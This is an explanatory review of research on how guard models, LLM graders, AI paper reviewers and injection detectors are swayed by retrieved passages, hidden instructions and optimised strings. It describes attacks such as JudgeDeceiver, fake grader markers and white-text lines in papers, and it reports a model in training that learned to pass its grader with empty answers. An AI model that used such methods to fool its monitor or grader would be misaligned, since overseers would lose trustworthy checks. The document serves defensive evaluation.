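Many assistants search a collection of documents before they answer and add the best matches to the prompt beside the user's question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A guard model that checks the finished prompt reads these documents too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how the added documents affect five models: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, two general models prompted to act as guards.

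Each guard judged 6,795 harmful requests from seven public test sets. It judged every request once alone and once with the five Wikipedia passages that a keyword search ranked highest for it. A harmless passage doesn't make a harmful request safe, so an ideal guard would give the same verdict both times. The researchers measured the departure from this ideal with a flip rate:

flip rate = (number of requests where g(x) ≠ g(x_RAG)) / (number of requests)

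Here g(x) is the verdict on the request alone, and g(x_RAG) is the verdict on the request with the passages. The flip rate averaged 10.9% and ranged from 3% to 24% across the five guards. On average, 72% of the flips were from "unsafe" to "safe". Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate, and about 90% of its flips were from "unsafe" to "safe". Since every request was harmful, its miss rate must have risen by about 24% × (0.9 − 0.1), or 19 percentage points.

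To test the guards on responses, the team collected 54,179 of them from eight language models. Each guard judged the same response twice, once with the passages in the user's side of the conversation and once without. Verdicts flipped in 8.4% of cases. The responses had no safe or unsafe labels, so the researchers checked 150 of the flips by hand. In 64% of those, the guard had been right without the passages and wrong with them. A guard's stability on requests poorly predicted its stability on responses. Llama Guard 4, the least stable guard on requests, was the most stable of the three Llama Guards on responses.

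The number of passages made little difference to how often verdicts flipped. A single passage caused most of the flips, and gpt-oss-20B's flip rate on responses rose only from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight. But on harmful requests, the share of Llama Guard 4's flips that made a right verdict wrong rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten. Some flips may be caused by the template that joins the passages to the request, because it adds its own sentence about how to answer. The researchers tested the template with one to ten passages, but not with none. Length alone can also change verdicts. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Overflip* that five of nine small guard models changed at least one verdict from malicious to harmless as the input grew longer.

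The relevance of the passages also had a modest effect. When random passages replaced the search results, four of the five guards flipped less often on responses, by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points. On requests, three guards flipped less often and two flipped more often. A different search method reduced most of the flip rates, but many flips remained.

The team then repeated the experiment with 1,569 harmless requests, chosen because they tend to trigger unnecessary refusals. About 14% of input verdicts flipped, but only a third of these flips made a right verdict wrong. Most flips therefore went towards "safe" whether the request was harmful or not, perhaps because the guards associate encyclopedia prose with harmless content. But more than a quarter of the flips on harmful requests, and a third of those on harmless ones, went towards "unsafe", and no single threshold can correct errors in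 both directions. A developer could cancel the effect by lowering the threshold only if the passages lowered the log-odds of "unsafe" by the same amount every time.

Two simple remedies achieved little. More reasoning reduced gpt-oss-120B's flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on responses. Telling the guards to ignore the passages reduced flips on responses for all five and on requests for three. But for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining flips on requests changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. A developer whose software can identify which part of the prompt came from the user could have the guard judge that part alone and check the documents separately.

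### Graders that pass an empty answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that a model they were training to answer questions began giving empty answers that its grader passed, though nobody had set out to fool the grader. The grader, Alibaba's general-purpose model Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference answer, and the training made the model more likely to produce whatever the grader passed. During training, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 further questions, 94% of its answers contained only a two-word heading that would normally introduce a solution. The grader passed about 90% of these empty answers.

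The researchers then tried ten near-empty answers on about 18,000 questions from five test sets. The answers were a blank space, three punctuation marks and six stock openings, including the word "solution" in four languages. The general-purpose graders received the question, the reference answer and the near-empty answer, with an instruction to reject anything unclear or incomplete, so they should have rejected every near-empty answer.

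| Grader | Average share passed | Highest share for one answer on one test set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a grader | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with extra training on bare openings | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These graders are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not describe current models.

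One explanation is that graders may have learned to associate the stock openings with correct solutions, because in training text those openings usually come before a worked solution. Some of the results fit this. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B passed the Chinese word for "solution" 88% of the time but the Japanese equivalent only 13% of the time. The two words have the same meaning and neither answers the question, so the difference probably reflects how familiar the model is with each word as the opening of a solution.

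An association with openings can't explain everything, because the same grader passed a blank space 89% of the time on grade-school mathematics. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the problem themselves and pass the candidate because their own result matches the reference answer. They had seen Claude Sonnet 4 do this. To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt, which left Qwen2.5-72B nothing to solve. Its average pass rate fell from 88% to zero on the grade-school problems and from 54% to zero on the competition problems, but only from 62% to 50% on a set of open-ended questions.

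The grader's solving the problem itself could therefore explain most of the wrong passes in mathematics, but few of those on the open-ended questions. If this explanation is right, the grader barely uses the empty answer rather than being persuaded by it. Its verdict would then depend too little on the text under review, whereas the guards in the Wikipedia experiment gave too much weight to irrelevant text.

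Asking the graders to think step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts didn't reliably help. Qwen2.5-72B's average pass rate fell from 67% to 51%, but the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 13% to 40%.

Zhao and colleagues proposed more training as a remedy. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as a wrong answer. They added these examples to 160,000 ordinary ones and trained Qwen2.5-7B on all of them. The new grader passed the near-empty answers 0.1% of the time, although none of the ten had appeared in the extra examples. It also agreed with human graders about as well as a version trained without the extra examples.

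That earlier version already passed only 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. So ordinary grading practice, with a slightly different prompt, had brought most of the improvement, and the extra examples removed most of the remaining passes. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) later tested the retrained grader on both the original ten short answers and newly found ones. The grader still passed almost none of the original ten, but it passed at least one of the new answers on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the test set.

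### Guard models that carry out the request

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts, 935 of them harmful. Two of the guards sometimes did what the prompt asked instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. They wrote disinformation articles, scripts for manipulating people and step-by-step instructions for things they should have flagged. Young calls this failure "helpful mode".

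If a guard writes an article on the subject a prompt named, that is more direct evidence that it followed the prompt than a changed verdict would be. A guard that wrongly answers "safe" may have followed the text, drawn a wrong conclusion from it or reacted to some irrelevant feature, and an observer can't tell which. But the guard's own instructions were to classify the text, and the request for an article appeared only in the text under review, so the model must have taken that text as a request to carry out. These prompts were not harmless, but most came from public collections of jailbreaks that people had written for chat assistants, so they didn't have to address the guard to affect it.

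The exact rates are less certain than the failure itself. Young found the cases with software that looked for long, conversational responses, and checked only a sample by hand. Young also ran each guard on each prompt only once, with a little randomness in its output.

Young suggests that the problem arises because the guards began as general-purpose assistants. Developers then trained them further on classification, and some prompts may bring back the older behaviour. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why only two of the ten guards showed the problem. Meta also built its Llama Guard models by training a general model further, and Young doesn't report the failure in them.

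Young also warns that a guard in helpful mode becomes a new source of harmful content. But users would see that content only if the surrounding software displayed the guard's output, which is normally unnecessary. A more likely danger is that the software can't find a verdict in the output and lets the prompt through by default. A developer can avoid this by having the software block the prompt or send it to a person unless the guard returns a clear "safe".

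### A test for accidental influence

Anyone who runs a monitor can measure accidental influence without knowing which verdicts are correct. The tester runs the monitor on a set of items, then adds the same irrelevant paragraph to each item and runs the monitor again. The share of verdicts that change is the flip rate. Many monitors generate text partly at random, so some verdicts would change even without the added paragraph. To correct for this, the tester also runs the monitor a second time on the original items and subtracts the share of verdicts that differ between those two runs from the flip rate.

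Suppose Maria's provider takes 500 emails and adds a paragraph about the weather to the end of each. The numbers are invented.

| Comparison | "Unsafe" to "safe" | "Safe" to "unsafe" | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged emails, run twice | 5 | 5 | 10 (2%) |
| Unchanged emails and emails with the paragraph | 36 | 9 | 45 (9%) |

The paragraph accounts for changes in about 9% − 2% = 7% of the verdicts. With 500 emails, the 9% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the effect is clearly larger than chance would produce. If the paragraph were equally likely to change a verdict in either direction, a split as uneven as 36 to 9 would occur less than once in a thousand tests. The number of blocked emails would fall by only 27, so a provider who compared only the totals would miss many of the 45 changes.

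Accuracy can hide changes in verdicts in the same way. Young ran five guards with seven sets of instructions each. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, so at least a fifth of its verdicts must have differed between the worst and the best instructions. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy stayed within one percentage point, but its verdicts may still have changed, because new errors and corrections cancel out.

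Simple subtraction can understate the effect when verdicts are very random. Let p be the probability that the monitor calls an email unsafe, and q the same probability after the addition. Two runs of the unchanged email disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), while a run without the addition and a run with it disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The difference is

(q − p)(1 − 2p)

If p is 0.5, this is zero no matter how much the added paragraph affects the verdict. A careful tester would therefore also run the altered emails twice and subtract the average of the two run-to-run rates. The result is (p − q)² averaged over the emails, which is zero only if the addition has no effect on any of them.

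When a monitor uses a fixed threshold, its verdicts contain little randomness to subtract, and She and colleagues set their guards to always choose the most probable token. Small numerical differences between runs can still change a borderline verdict, so running the unchanged items a second time is an easy precaution. If the monitor's probabilities are available, the tester should also compare the log-odds, which can shift without changing a verdict.

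The test items should include harmful and harmless text, some of it near the threshold. The tester should try several additions, since any one paragraph may happen not to affect the verdict. The additions must also be irrelevant. A paragraph about late payments could be evidence in an email about invoices, so a changed verdict might be correct.

Researchers can use a similar comparison to check their own experiments. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) tested which of five prompt layouts best protects a grader from attack. They first had seven models mark ordinary answers in each layout to see whether the layout alone changed the marks. In most cases it made no practical difference, which is some evidence that newer models are fairly stable under harmless changes of format. But changing the layout shifted Qwen3-8B's results by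 about 20 percentage points in one task. In another, the share of Claude Haiku 4.5's marks that the scoring program could read varied from 32% to 72%. An unreadable mark counts as a failed attack, so without this check Haiku would have appeared more resistant in some layouts just because it had formatted its marks differently.

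## Whether hidden instructions can decide a verdict

The Wikipedia passages in the previous section changed verdicts, but nobody chose which way. An attacker needs the change to favour a specific text and to be large enough to alter the decision. The best evidence on whether this is possible comes from language models that grade work, because they have to read what they score and researchers have attacked them often. They are also fairly easy targets, since a student who hides a line in an essay wants only a higher mark and doesn't have to hijack a second model as well.

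### Early attacks on graders

*Exploring the Robustness of Model-Graded Evaluations and Automated Interpretability* (Lermen and Kvapil, 2023) presents a proof-of-concept attack on evaluations in which one OpenAI model grades another's answers. In one test, the grader rated ten answers about fruit for humour, from 1 to 5. When the researchers added an instruction to score highly, GPT-3.5's average rose from 2.9 to 4.1, but GPT-4's stayed at about 2. GPT-4 wrote in one explanation that the instruction was not part of the joke. But it gave all ten answers a 5 when the researchers instead added text that announced a score, as if the grading were over, followed by a simple sum whose answer was 5.

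The researchers also had graders rate 24 plans for how deceptive they were. A similar trick with a sum lowered GPT-4's average rating from 2.9 to 1.3. A sentence claiming that the plan was not deceptive raised the average to 3.3, though with only 24 plans the increase could be chance. Lermen and Kvapil point out that trying to influence the grader is itself a kind of deception, so a higher rating would be reasonable.

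Their third test used 15 arithmetic puzzles. The grader's prompt put clear markers around each submission and asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3.5 solved eight of the puzzles honestly. The researchers then had it copy a text that imitated the closing marker, gave a made-up assessment and presented a much easier puzzle with a correct answer. The grader accepted 14 of the 15 submissions. Readers had broken the 2022 prompt checker in a similar way, and both attacks relied on knowing the checker's prompt. Any monitored model's own text can sway its monitor, and Lermen and Kvapil worry that a more capable model might one day address its grader without being asked.

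In 2024, an attack called JudgeDeceiver replaced handwritten instructions with an automatic search. Al Masoud and colleagues describe how it adds a string of tokens to one candidate answer, then adjusts the string to make the grader choose that answer wherever it appears in the list and to make the string look natural. The attacker doesn't know the competing answers, so the search uses invented ones. On four open models, JudgeDeceiver succeeded in 89% to 99% of attempts on average, compared with at most about 40% for handwritten instructions. Strings found using Llama 3 8B also worked 88% of the time on Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% on GPT-4.

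Other researchers used a small open model to find phrases, some as short as four words, that raised the scores it gave. The same phrases also raised the scores given by larger models, including GPT-3.5. Graders that scored one text at a time were more vulnerable than graders that compared two.

All of these results are on models that are now old, and some of those models were more vulnerable than others. In another set of experiments that Al Masoud and colleagues review, attacks succeeded 50% to 68% of the time on open models and 27% to 44% on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Using several graders together reduced the success rate but did not stop the attacks. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 39% against a committee of three models, 27% against five and 19% against seven.

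### Attacking the decision or the reasons for it

A grader often writes a justification as well as a verdict. Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, compared attacks on the verdict with attacks on the justification. They took pairs of answers that people had already compared, added a short suffix to one answer, and counted how often the grader changed its verdict in that answer's favour.

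Let x be the question, a and b the two answers, and δ the suffix added to b. The attack on the decision searches for the δ that maximises

P(B | x, a, b + δ) − P(A | x, a, b + δ)

where A and B are the verdicts for each answer. If those are the only two possible outputs, this difference equals tanh(L/2), where L is the log-odds of B over A. It rises whenever L rises, so the search is simply pushing up the log-odds, and the verdict changes once L passes zero.

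The objective for the attack on the justification adds the probabilities of favourable words in the grader's explanation, such as "accurate", and subtracts those of unfavourable words. It also adds the probability of verdict B.

| Text added to the answer | Verdicts changed, Qwen2.5-3B | Verdicts changed, Falcon3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Tokens of a successful attack, shuffled | 2.8% | 3.1% |
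| Plain request to choose the answer | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Text optimised for the justification | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| JudgeDeceiver | 22.8% | 24.1% |
| Text optimised for the decision | 31.2% | 32.4% |

The first row shows accidental influence, and the last shows deliberate influence by an attacker. The optimised text changed more than twenty times as many verdicts as random text of the same length. Shuffling its tokens removed most of the effect, so the attack depended on the order of the tokens as well as the choice of tokens.

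Optimising for the justification probably worked less well because the search had to target many words at once. But the table includes only changed verdicts, so the 15% to 17% doesn't measure how often the explanation became more favourable. An editor who reads the explanation and ignores the score could be misled even when the verdict stays the same.

JudgeDeceiver succeeded about a quarter as often in this study as in its original tests, although both studies used questions from the same public collection. Maloyan and colleagues treat it as a universal template that needs no new search for each pair, which may explain some of the difference. Success rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even for an attack with the same name. Both graders in this study were also very small. The search that Maloyan and colleagues describe uses gradients, which require access to the model's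 internals, although they write that an attacker needs only the model's probabilities.

### Question sheets with a hidden line

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Easily Fooled?*, gave six models PDF sheets with one or two problems, such as 1 + 2, that a model was very unlikely to get wrong by accident. Some sheets had an extra line at the top with an instruction to give a particular answer, in black text or in white text that a person wouldn't see.

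On the sheets with one question, GPT-4o gave the dictated answer every time, in either colour, even when that answer wasn't among the options. DeepSeek-V3 followed the black line but ignored the white one. Three models that reason before they answer (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) never gave a wrong answer dictated by the white line. The black line misled DeepSeek-R1 on both kinds of question and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the true-or-false ones, but it never misled o3. When warned to ignore such instructions, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still followed the black line on the true-or-false question.

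Visible instructions worked better than hidden ones, which is odd because a model reading plain text can't tell which words were white on the page. The software that opens the file may explain the difference. None of the models could see the white line in a screenshot, so they would miss it if a service converted the pages to images. Some of the apparent resistance to hidden text may therefore come from the file reader rather than the model.

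The sample was tiny, and the results contain at least one likely error. On a sheet with no added line, DeepSeek-V3 is recorded as choosing an option that didn't exist. The models were also answering questions, not grading someone else's answers. Their prompts contained little besides the question to counter the dictating line, whereas a real grader also has a developer's instructions and a set of criteria. The experiment shows that GPT-4o would follow a stray line in a document, but not how often such a line would sway a grader.

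### Papers addressed to an AI reviewer

Many researchers now use language models when they review papers submitted to journals and conferences, which gives authors a practical reason to hide instructions in their papers. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Nature* survey in which more than half of researchers said that they use AI tools for peer review, often against the rules. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that AI wrote up to 21% of the reviews at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Another conference, AAAI, has introduced an official AI assessment of submissions.

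In 2025, *Nature* and *The Guardian* reported that authors had hidden instructions in preprints, papers posted online before or during review. According to Li and colleagues, some authors used white text on a white background or zero-width characters to ask the model for praise or tell it to leave out weaknesses. ICLR responded by classifying such instructions as research misconduct in its 2026 policy. ICML, another of the field's main conferences, now lets reviewers use language models under one of two policies, if the tools protect the papers' privacy.

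These reports show that authors tried to influence AI reviewers, but not that anyone got a paper accepted this way. Li and colleagues cite no such case. A reviewer may not have used a model or may have disagreed with it, and an editor makes the final decision. The evidence on how hidden instructions affect scores comes from experiments.

Sahoo and colleagues tested 13 models on up to 200 documents, mostly real ICLR submissions. They hid instructions in tiny white text on the last page, using 15 kinds of attack. Some disguised the instruction with unusual symbols or spelling, some presented the review as a different task, such as testing software, and others used made-up endorsements from experts. The models scored each paper out of 35, and every five points raised the decision one step, starting from strong reject.

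The best disguised attacks raised the average score by about 14 points on Mistral Small 22B and 13.5 on Gemma 3 27B. A paper that began at 12, a weak reject, would end at about 26, an accept. In the worst combination of model and attack, 86% of decisions changed. Invented endorsements sometimes backfired, lowering scores by about four points on Falcon 3 10B and Gemma 3 27B, so a model that followed a disguised command could still count a dubious claim against the paper. Another model, Tülu 3 8B, raised scores by about 7.2 points under many quite different attacks. It seems to stop evaluating when the input is strange rather than following the instructions, but the higher score benefits the paper's author in either case.

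Sahoo and colleagues also included blank conference templates, which have the layout of a paper but no science. If a grader accepts one after an attack, the acceptance can't be explained by merits overlooked in the first review.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) attacked whole review systems, which use several prompts and sometimes several models. They inserted text after the conclusion of 50 rejected papers, and a separate model then estimated a score out of 10 from the wording of each review. The average score rose by 0.7, 0.7, 1.7 and 2.4 points for the four systems. One of the smaller increases came from a system in which a model that never receives the inserted text writes the final summary, which may have helped. But that system's own scores still rose by 1.3 points, because the inserted text had already changed the reviews that the model summarised.

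The other small change, an average rise of 0.7 points, is misleading. It came from the researchers' own system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, which detected the inserted text in 8 of the 50 papers and treated most of those cases as serious ethical violations. If those eight papers had lost five points each, the other 42 would have had to gain about 1.8 points each to produce that average. Teo and colleagues say the text strongly influenced all four systems, and the changes in this one varied more from paper to paper than those in the other three.

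They think the system noticed the inserted words partly because Claude received each PDF as both text and images, and the words appeared only in the text. The sample was only 50 papers, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 29%.

### Do newer models resist better?

Li and colleagues made the clearest comparison, because they tested 12 dated models with the same instruction. They put one hidden line at the top of each of 898 papers from three conferences, using an altered font so that a person would see an ordinary copyright notice while software extracting the text would get the instruction. They then counted how many papers rose from a score below 8 out of 10 without the line to 8 or higher with it, when scored by the same model.

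| Model | Version date | Low-scored papers raised to 8 or more (lowest and highest of three conferences) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 26–94% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | April 2025 | 12–58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 65–71% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 7–8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0–8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 63–69% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 25–68% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.3–5% |
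| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 63–71% |

OpenAI's models improved with almost every release, while Google's didn't improve at all in eleven months. The newest model in the test was among the easiest to influence. A model's developer therefore predicted its resistance better than its release date did. Most of the models tested are small and cheap, so the table doesn't show how Google's or Anthropic's largest models would have done. It also doesn't cover models released after May 2026.

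Some of the differences between models come from how strictly they mark, but strictness doesn't explain GPT-5.4's low figure. It scored nearly every paper below 8 to begin with, so many papers needed a large increase to reach 8, but the line raised its score by any amount in only 9.5% of cases. Some of those increases may have been ordinary variation, since papers picked for their low scores tend to score higher on a second reading, and Li and colleagues didn't run the unaltered papers twice to check for this. Such variation can't plausibly account for rates above 60%.

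The table also shows that one model's results can vary widely between sets of papers. GPT-4o-mini raised 94% of its low-scored papers from NeurIPS 2022 to 8 or more, but only 26% of those from ICLR 2025. The cause is unclear. The two conferences have different marking scales, but the rate was 92% for ICLR 2023, which had the same scale as ICLR 2025. A developer who tested a grader on a single set of papers could have got a very reassuring or a very alarming result.

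The rates also cover only one wording in one position. In a follow-up on Gemini 3 Flash, moving the line to the end of the paper raised the success rate to 87%. Repeating it up to nine times made no consistent difference. Wording had the largest effect, and the best version worked on nearly every paper. GPT-5.4's low rate is good evidence that it resists one blunt instruction, but an author who tried several versions might succeed more often.

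A model's size predicts its resistance to attack no better than its release date does. In Sahoo and colleagues' tests of open models, Qwen3 30B's scores moved by at most 2.3 points out of 35, while those of Gemma 3 27B, which is nearly as large, moved by more than 13. In the GPT-5 family, the larger model did better. Two attacks that raised GPT-5-mini's scores by 1.8 and 1.6 points changed GPT-5's by 0.3 and −0.1. Even GPT-5-mini's increases are less than half of a five-point step, so most papers would have kept their original decision.

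A model that resists injected instructions as a grader may still follow them in another task. *INFUSE* (2026) tested injections against agents and found that they succeeded 26% of the time on GPT-5, 13% on GPT-5.4 and 8% on GPT-5-Nano, the smallest of the three. These attacks differed from the ones GPT-5 faced as a reviewer, so the 26% doesn't contradict its near immunity in that role. GPT-5-Nano's low rate may partly be because a less capable agent sometimes fails to complete the attacker's task. Limited ability doesn't protect a grader in this way, because the attacker only needs a higher score, which any grader can output.

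### A commercial grader

Researchers have also attacked PAI-Judge, a grader that Alibaba sells as a service. Al Masoud and colleagues report that conventional attacks failed against its internal defences, but that an attack succeeded when they used a search to refine its text over many rounds and added a long stretch of irrelevant text to the end. The grader's average subscores rose from about 1.5 to more than 6.

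This is a deployed product with active defences, so it is harder to attack than a model with only a prompt. A test using only the conventional attacks would have made it look secure.

The same research project tested 15 attacks on 12 models and found that changing the grader's prompt template could alter its robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Models grading translations were much easier to influence than models grading mathematics, perhaps because a mathematical answer gives the model something definite to check. Developers can use these findings because they control the template and can sometimes choose a task with a checkable answer.

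### What the attacker needs

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden line in plain language (Li and colleagues) | No knowledge of the grader | 0% to 94% of low-scored papers raised to 8 or more, leaving out models with very few such papers |
| Imitation of the grader's prompt (Lermen and Kvapil) | The prompt, or a good guess at it | 14 of 15 submissions accepted, up from 8 |
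| String found on an open model (JudgeDeceiver) | A similar model to practise on | 79% on GPT-4, 88% on Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Text optimised for the decision (Maloyan and colleagues) | The grader's internals | 31% to 32% of verdicts changed |
| Refined text with long padding (PAI-Judge) | Many rounds of refinement | Average subscores up from about 1.5 to over 6 |

The success rates don't rise with the attacker's access, because each study used different graders and counted success differently. A plain sentence succeeded more often against GPT-4o-mini than a gradient search did against two small open models. Access probably matters most against a grader that has learned to ignore plain sentences, as PAI-Judge apparently had.

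Attackers also differ in how much they can practise. A paper's author usually submits it once, doesn't know whether the reviewer will use a model or which one, and receives the reviews weeks later. But the author can try different versions on popular chat models beforehand, and JudgeDeceiver's results suggest that text that works on one model will sometimes work on another. Someone using a public chatbot with a guard model can see after each message whether it got past the guard. A model in training, like the one in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that learned to give empty answers, may get the most practice.

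Being caught also has different consequences for a paper's author than for the stranger who emails Maria. The author's name is on the paper, and ICLR now treats a hidden instruction as misconduct even if it has no effect. In separate tests, GPT-5.4 followed hidden instructions about 2% of the time, and a system built on Claude Sonnet 4 noticed them about 16% of the time. If a grader had both rates, an author would be foolish to try. The stranger uses a disposable address, so he can ignore the risk of being caught and send another email.

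## Whether detectors built to find injections escape the problem

A detector only has to decide whether a text contains an injection, while a grader has to judge the text's quality, and a hidden instruction interferes with that judgment. A detector's developers know that attackers will try to sway it, so they can train it on such attempts. If specialising a monitor protects it, detectors should benefit most. There are four main detector designs, and the stranger's email can affect each one differently.

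| Design | How it reaches a verdict | What untrusted text can do inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted general model | Writes an answer to a question about the text | Give the model instructions, mislead it or shift its answer by accident |
| Small trained classifier | Computes a score for each of a few fixed labels | Shift the scores |
| Activation-based detector | Computes a score from another model's internal numbers | Shift those numbers, and with them the score |
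| Known-answer detection | Tests whether a model can still do a simple task with the text in its prompt | Disrupt the task, which raises the alarm, or leave it undisturbed |

Two guard models in "helpful mode" wrote an article on request. A classifier with fixed labels can't do that, but in every row of the table the text still affects the verdict.

### Prompted models and small classifiers

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compared several detectors on short texts from seven everyday tasks, such as spam detection and summarising. When simply asked whether a text contained injected instructions, Mistral-7B, a small general model, said yes for 89% to 100% of the clean texts, depending on the task. It also missed 8% to 100% of the injections from one strong attack, depending on what the attacker wanted done. Meta's PromptGuard, a small classifier, missed none of those injections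 but flagged 60% to 100% of the clean texts. As with the overly strict checker of 2022, its low miss rate is therefore weak evidence that it can tell injected text from clean text.

Newer general models do much better. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates agents in banking, office, Slack and travel applications. Without a detector, two kinds of attack each succeeded 22% of the time. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which can read a written policy, they succeeded 7% and 5% of the time, and the agent still completed 73% of its ordinary tasks, the same share as without a detector. PromptGuard, a smaller classifier built to detect injections, only reduced attack success to 13%, and the agent completed just 40% of its tasks.

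### Detection by known answer

Known-answer detection doesn't ask a model for its opinion of the text. It works as follows:

1. Software generates a random secret key, such as seven letters.
2. It tells a language model to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows.
3. It adds the untrusted text to the end of this prompt and runs the model.
4. If the key appears in the output, the software treats the text as clean. If the key is missing, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text, so the software flags it.

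The detector therefore relies on its own susceptibility to injection to detect attacks. This gives it one advantage over a prompted model. If the stranger's email gets the model to answer "safe", the key will be missing and the software will raise the alarm. To evade the detector, the email has to make Maria's assistant forward the invoices while the detector's model still does what the developer asked.

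A model that resists injections makes a poor detector. Liu and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained to ignore injected instructions, and the models missed 99% and 95% of the attacks in an adaptive test. About one in twenty of the missed texts still made the same model carry out the attacker's task during its ordinary work. A text that passes the check may still be harmful elsewhere, because whether a model follows an injection depends partly on the instruction that comes before it.

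DataSentinel makes the detection model more susceptible on purpose. Its training is a game between a simulated attacker and the developer. For a text x, define

A(x) = −ln P(key | check, x)

B(x) = −ln P(attacker's output | main model's task, x)

A is small when the detection model is likely to repeat the key, and B is small when the main model is likely to do what the attacker wants. The attacker searches for a contaminated text x_c that makes

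−A(x_c) − αB(x_c)

as large as possible, which means passing the check and hijacking the main model at once. The developer then adjusts the detection model to make

−A(x_c) + βA(x_clean)

as small as possible, averaged over many texts. This makes the key unlikely to appear after a contaminated text and likely to appear after a clean one. The weights α and β were both 1 in the experiments. The two sides took turns for three rounds, which required about three hours on one graphics card, or $0.90 of rented computing.

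The results were very good on the attacks that Liu and colleagues tried:

| Test | Ordinary known-answer detection | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Clean texts flagged | 1–10% | 0–1% |
| Misses, strong existing attack | 0–21% | 0–1% |
| Misses, optimised adaptive attack with a different task | 18–53% | 0–6% |
| Misses, optimised adaptive attack with the same task | 93% | 87% |

In the last row, the attacker wanted the main model to keep doing its own task of judging whether a text was positive or negative, but to give the attacker's chosen answer. Misleading data can achieve this without any instruction, so the check has nothing to detect. A grader faces a similar attack when a candidate wants it to keep grading but give a higher mark.

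The low figures in the other rows depended on how hard the attacker searched. Liu and colleagues ran 50 steps of a search method that normally takes 500, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). When Nasr and colleagues attacked DataSentinel with a different method, they bypassed it in every case, and the main model did the attacker's task about as well as it would with no defence. They used spam detection and the positive-or-negative task. Liu and colleagues had measured a miss rate of 1% on the same pair for one direction of attack. Another 2025 analysis found that known-answer detection relies on the false assumption that injected text does not react to the check.

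DataSentinel also did poorly on longer material. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it reduced attack success on AgentDojo only from 22% to about 14%. With DataSentinel in use, the agent's score on ordinary steps in a benchmark of web pages fell from 99% to 42%, and its score on questions about several documents fell from 58% to 14%. False alarms probably explain most of these losses. DataSentinel was trained on short news items, and a long web page contains many harmless phrases that could distract a model deliberately made susceptible to injections.

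### AgentWatcher's excerpts and rules

AgentWatcher gives its monitor less text to judge and more guidance on how to judge it. When an agent proposes an action, a language model first processes the user's task, the untrusted text and the action together. Software then reads the model's attention weights to estimate which parts of the text led to the action. Let v_i be the average weight that the words of the action place on token i of the text. Each group of ten neighbouring tokens gets the score

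S(i) = (v_i + v_{i+1} + … + v_{i+9}) / 10

The software keeps the three highest-scoring groups, with 150 tokens before each and 50 after, as long as these excerpts don't overlap. The monitor therefore reads at most 630 tokens of a long history. The surrounding tokens matter because attention often concentrates on a few tokens, such as full stops, so most of an injected sentence may receive little attention.

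The monitor is a small Qwen model that Wang and colleagues trained further on 20,000 examples, half of which contained injections. It receives the excerpts, a short summary of the user's task, the proposed action and ten written rules. Under these rules, injections include text that overrides the user's task, requests for secrets or for something beyond the task, and fake system messages. The monitor writes a brief explanation and answers yes or no. If it answers yes, it also copies out the injected instruction so a developer can see what it flagged.

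Under additional rules for agents with tools, an instruction doesn't count as an injection if the agent has to follow it to do the user's task, and neither does content from a source the user named. These exceptions make sense if Maria asks her assistant to do what a colleague's email says. But if she asks it to go through all the new mail, the monitor might count the stranger's email as coming from a source she named.

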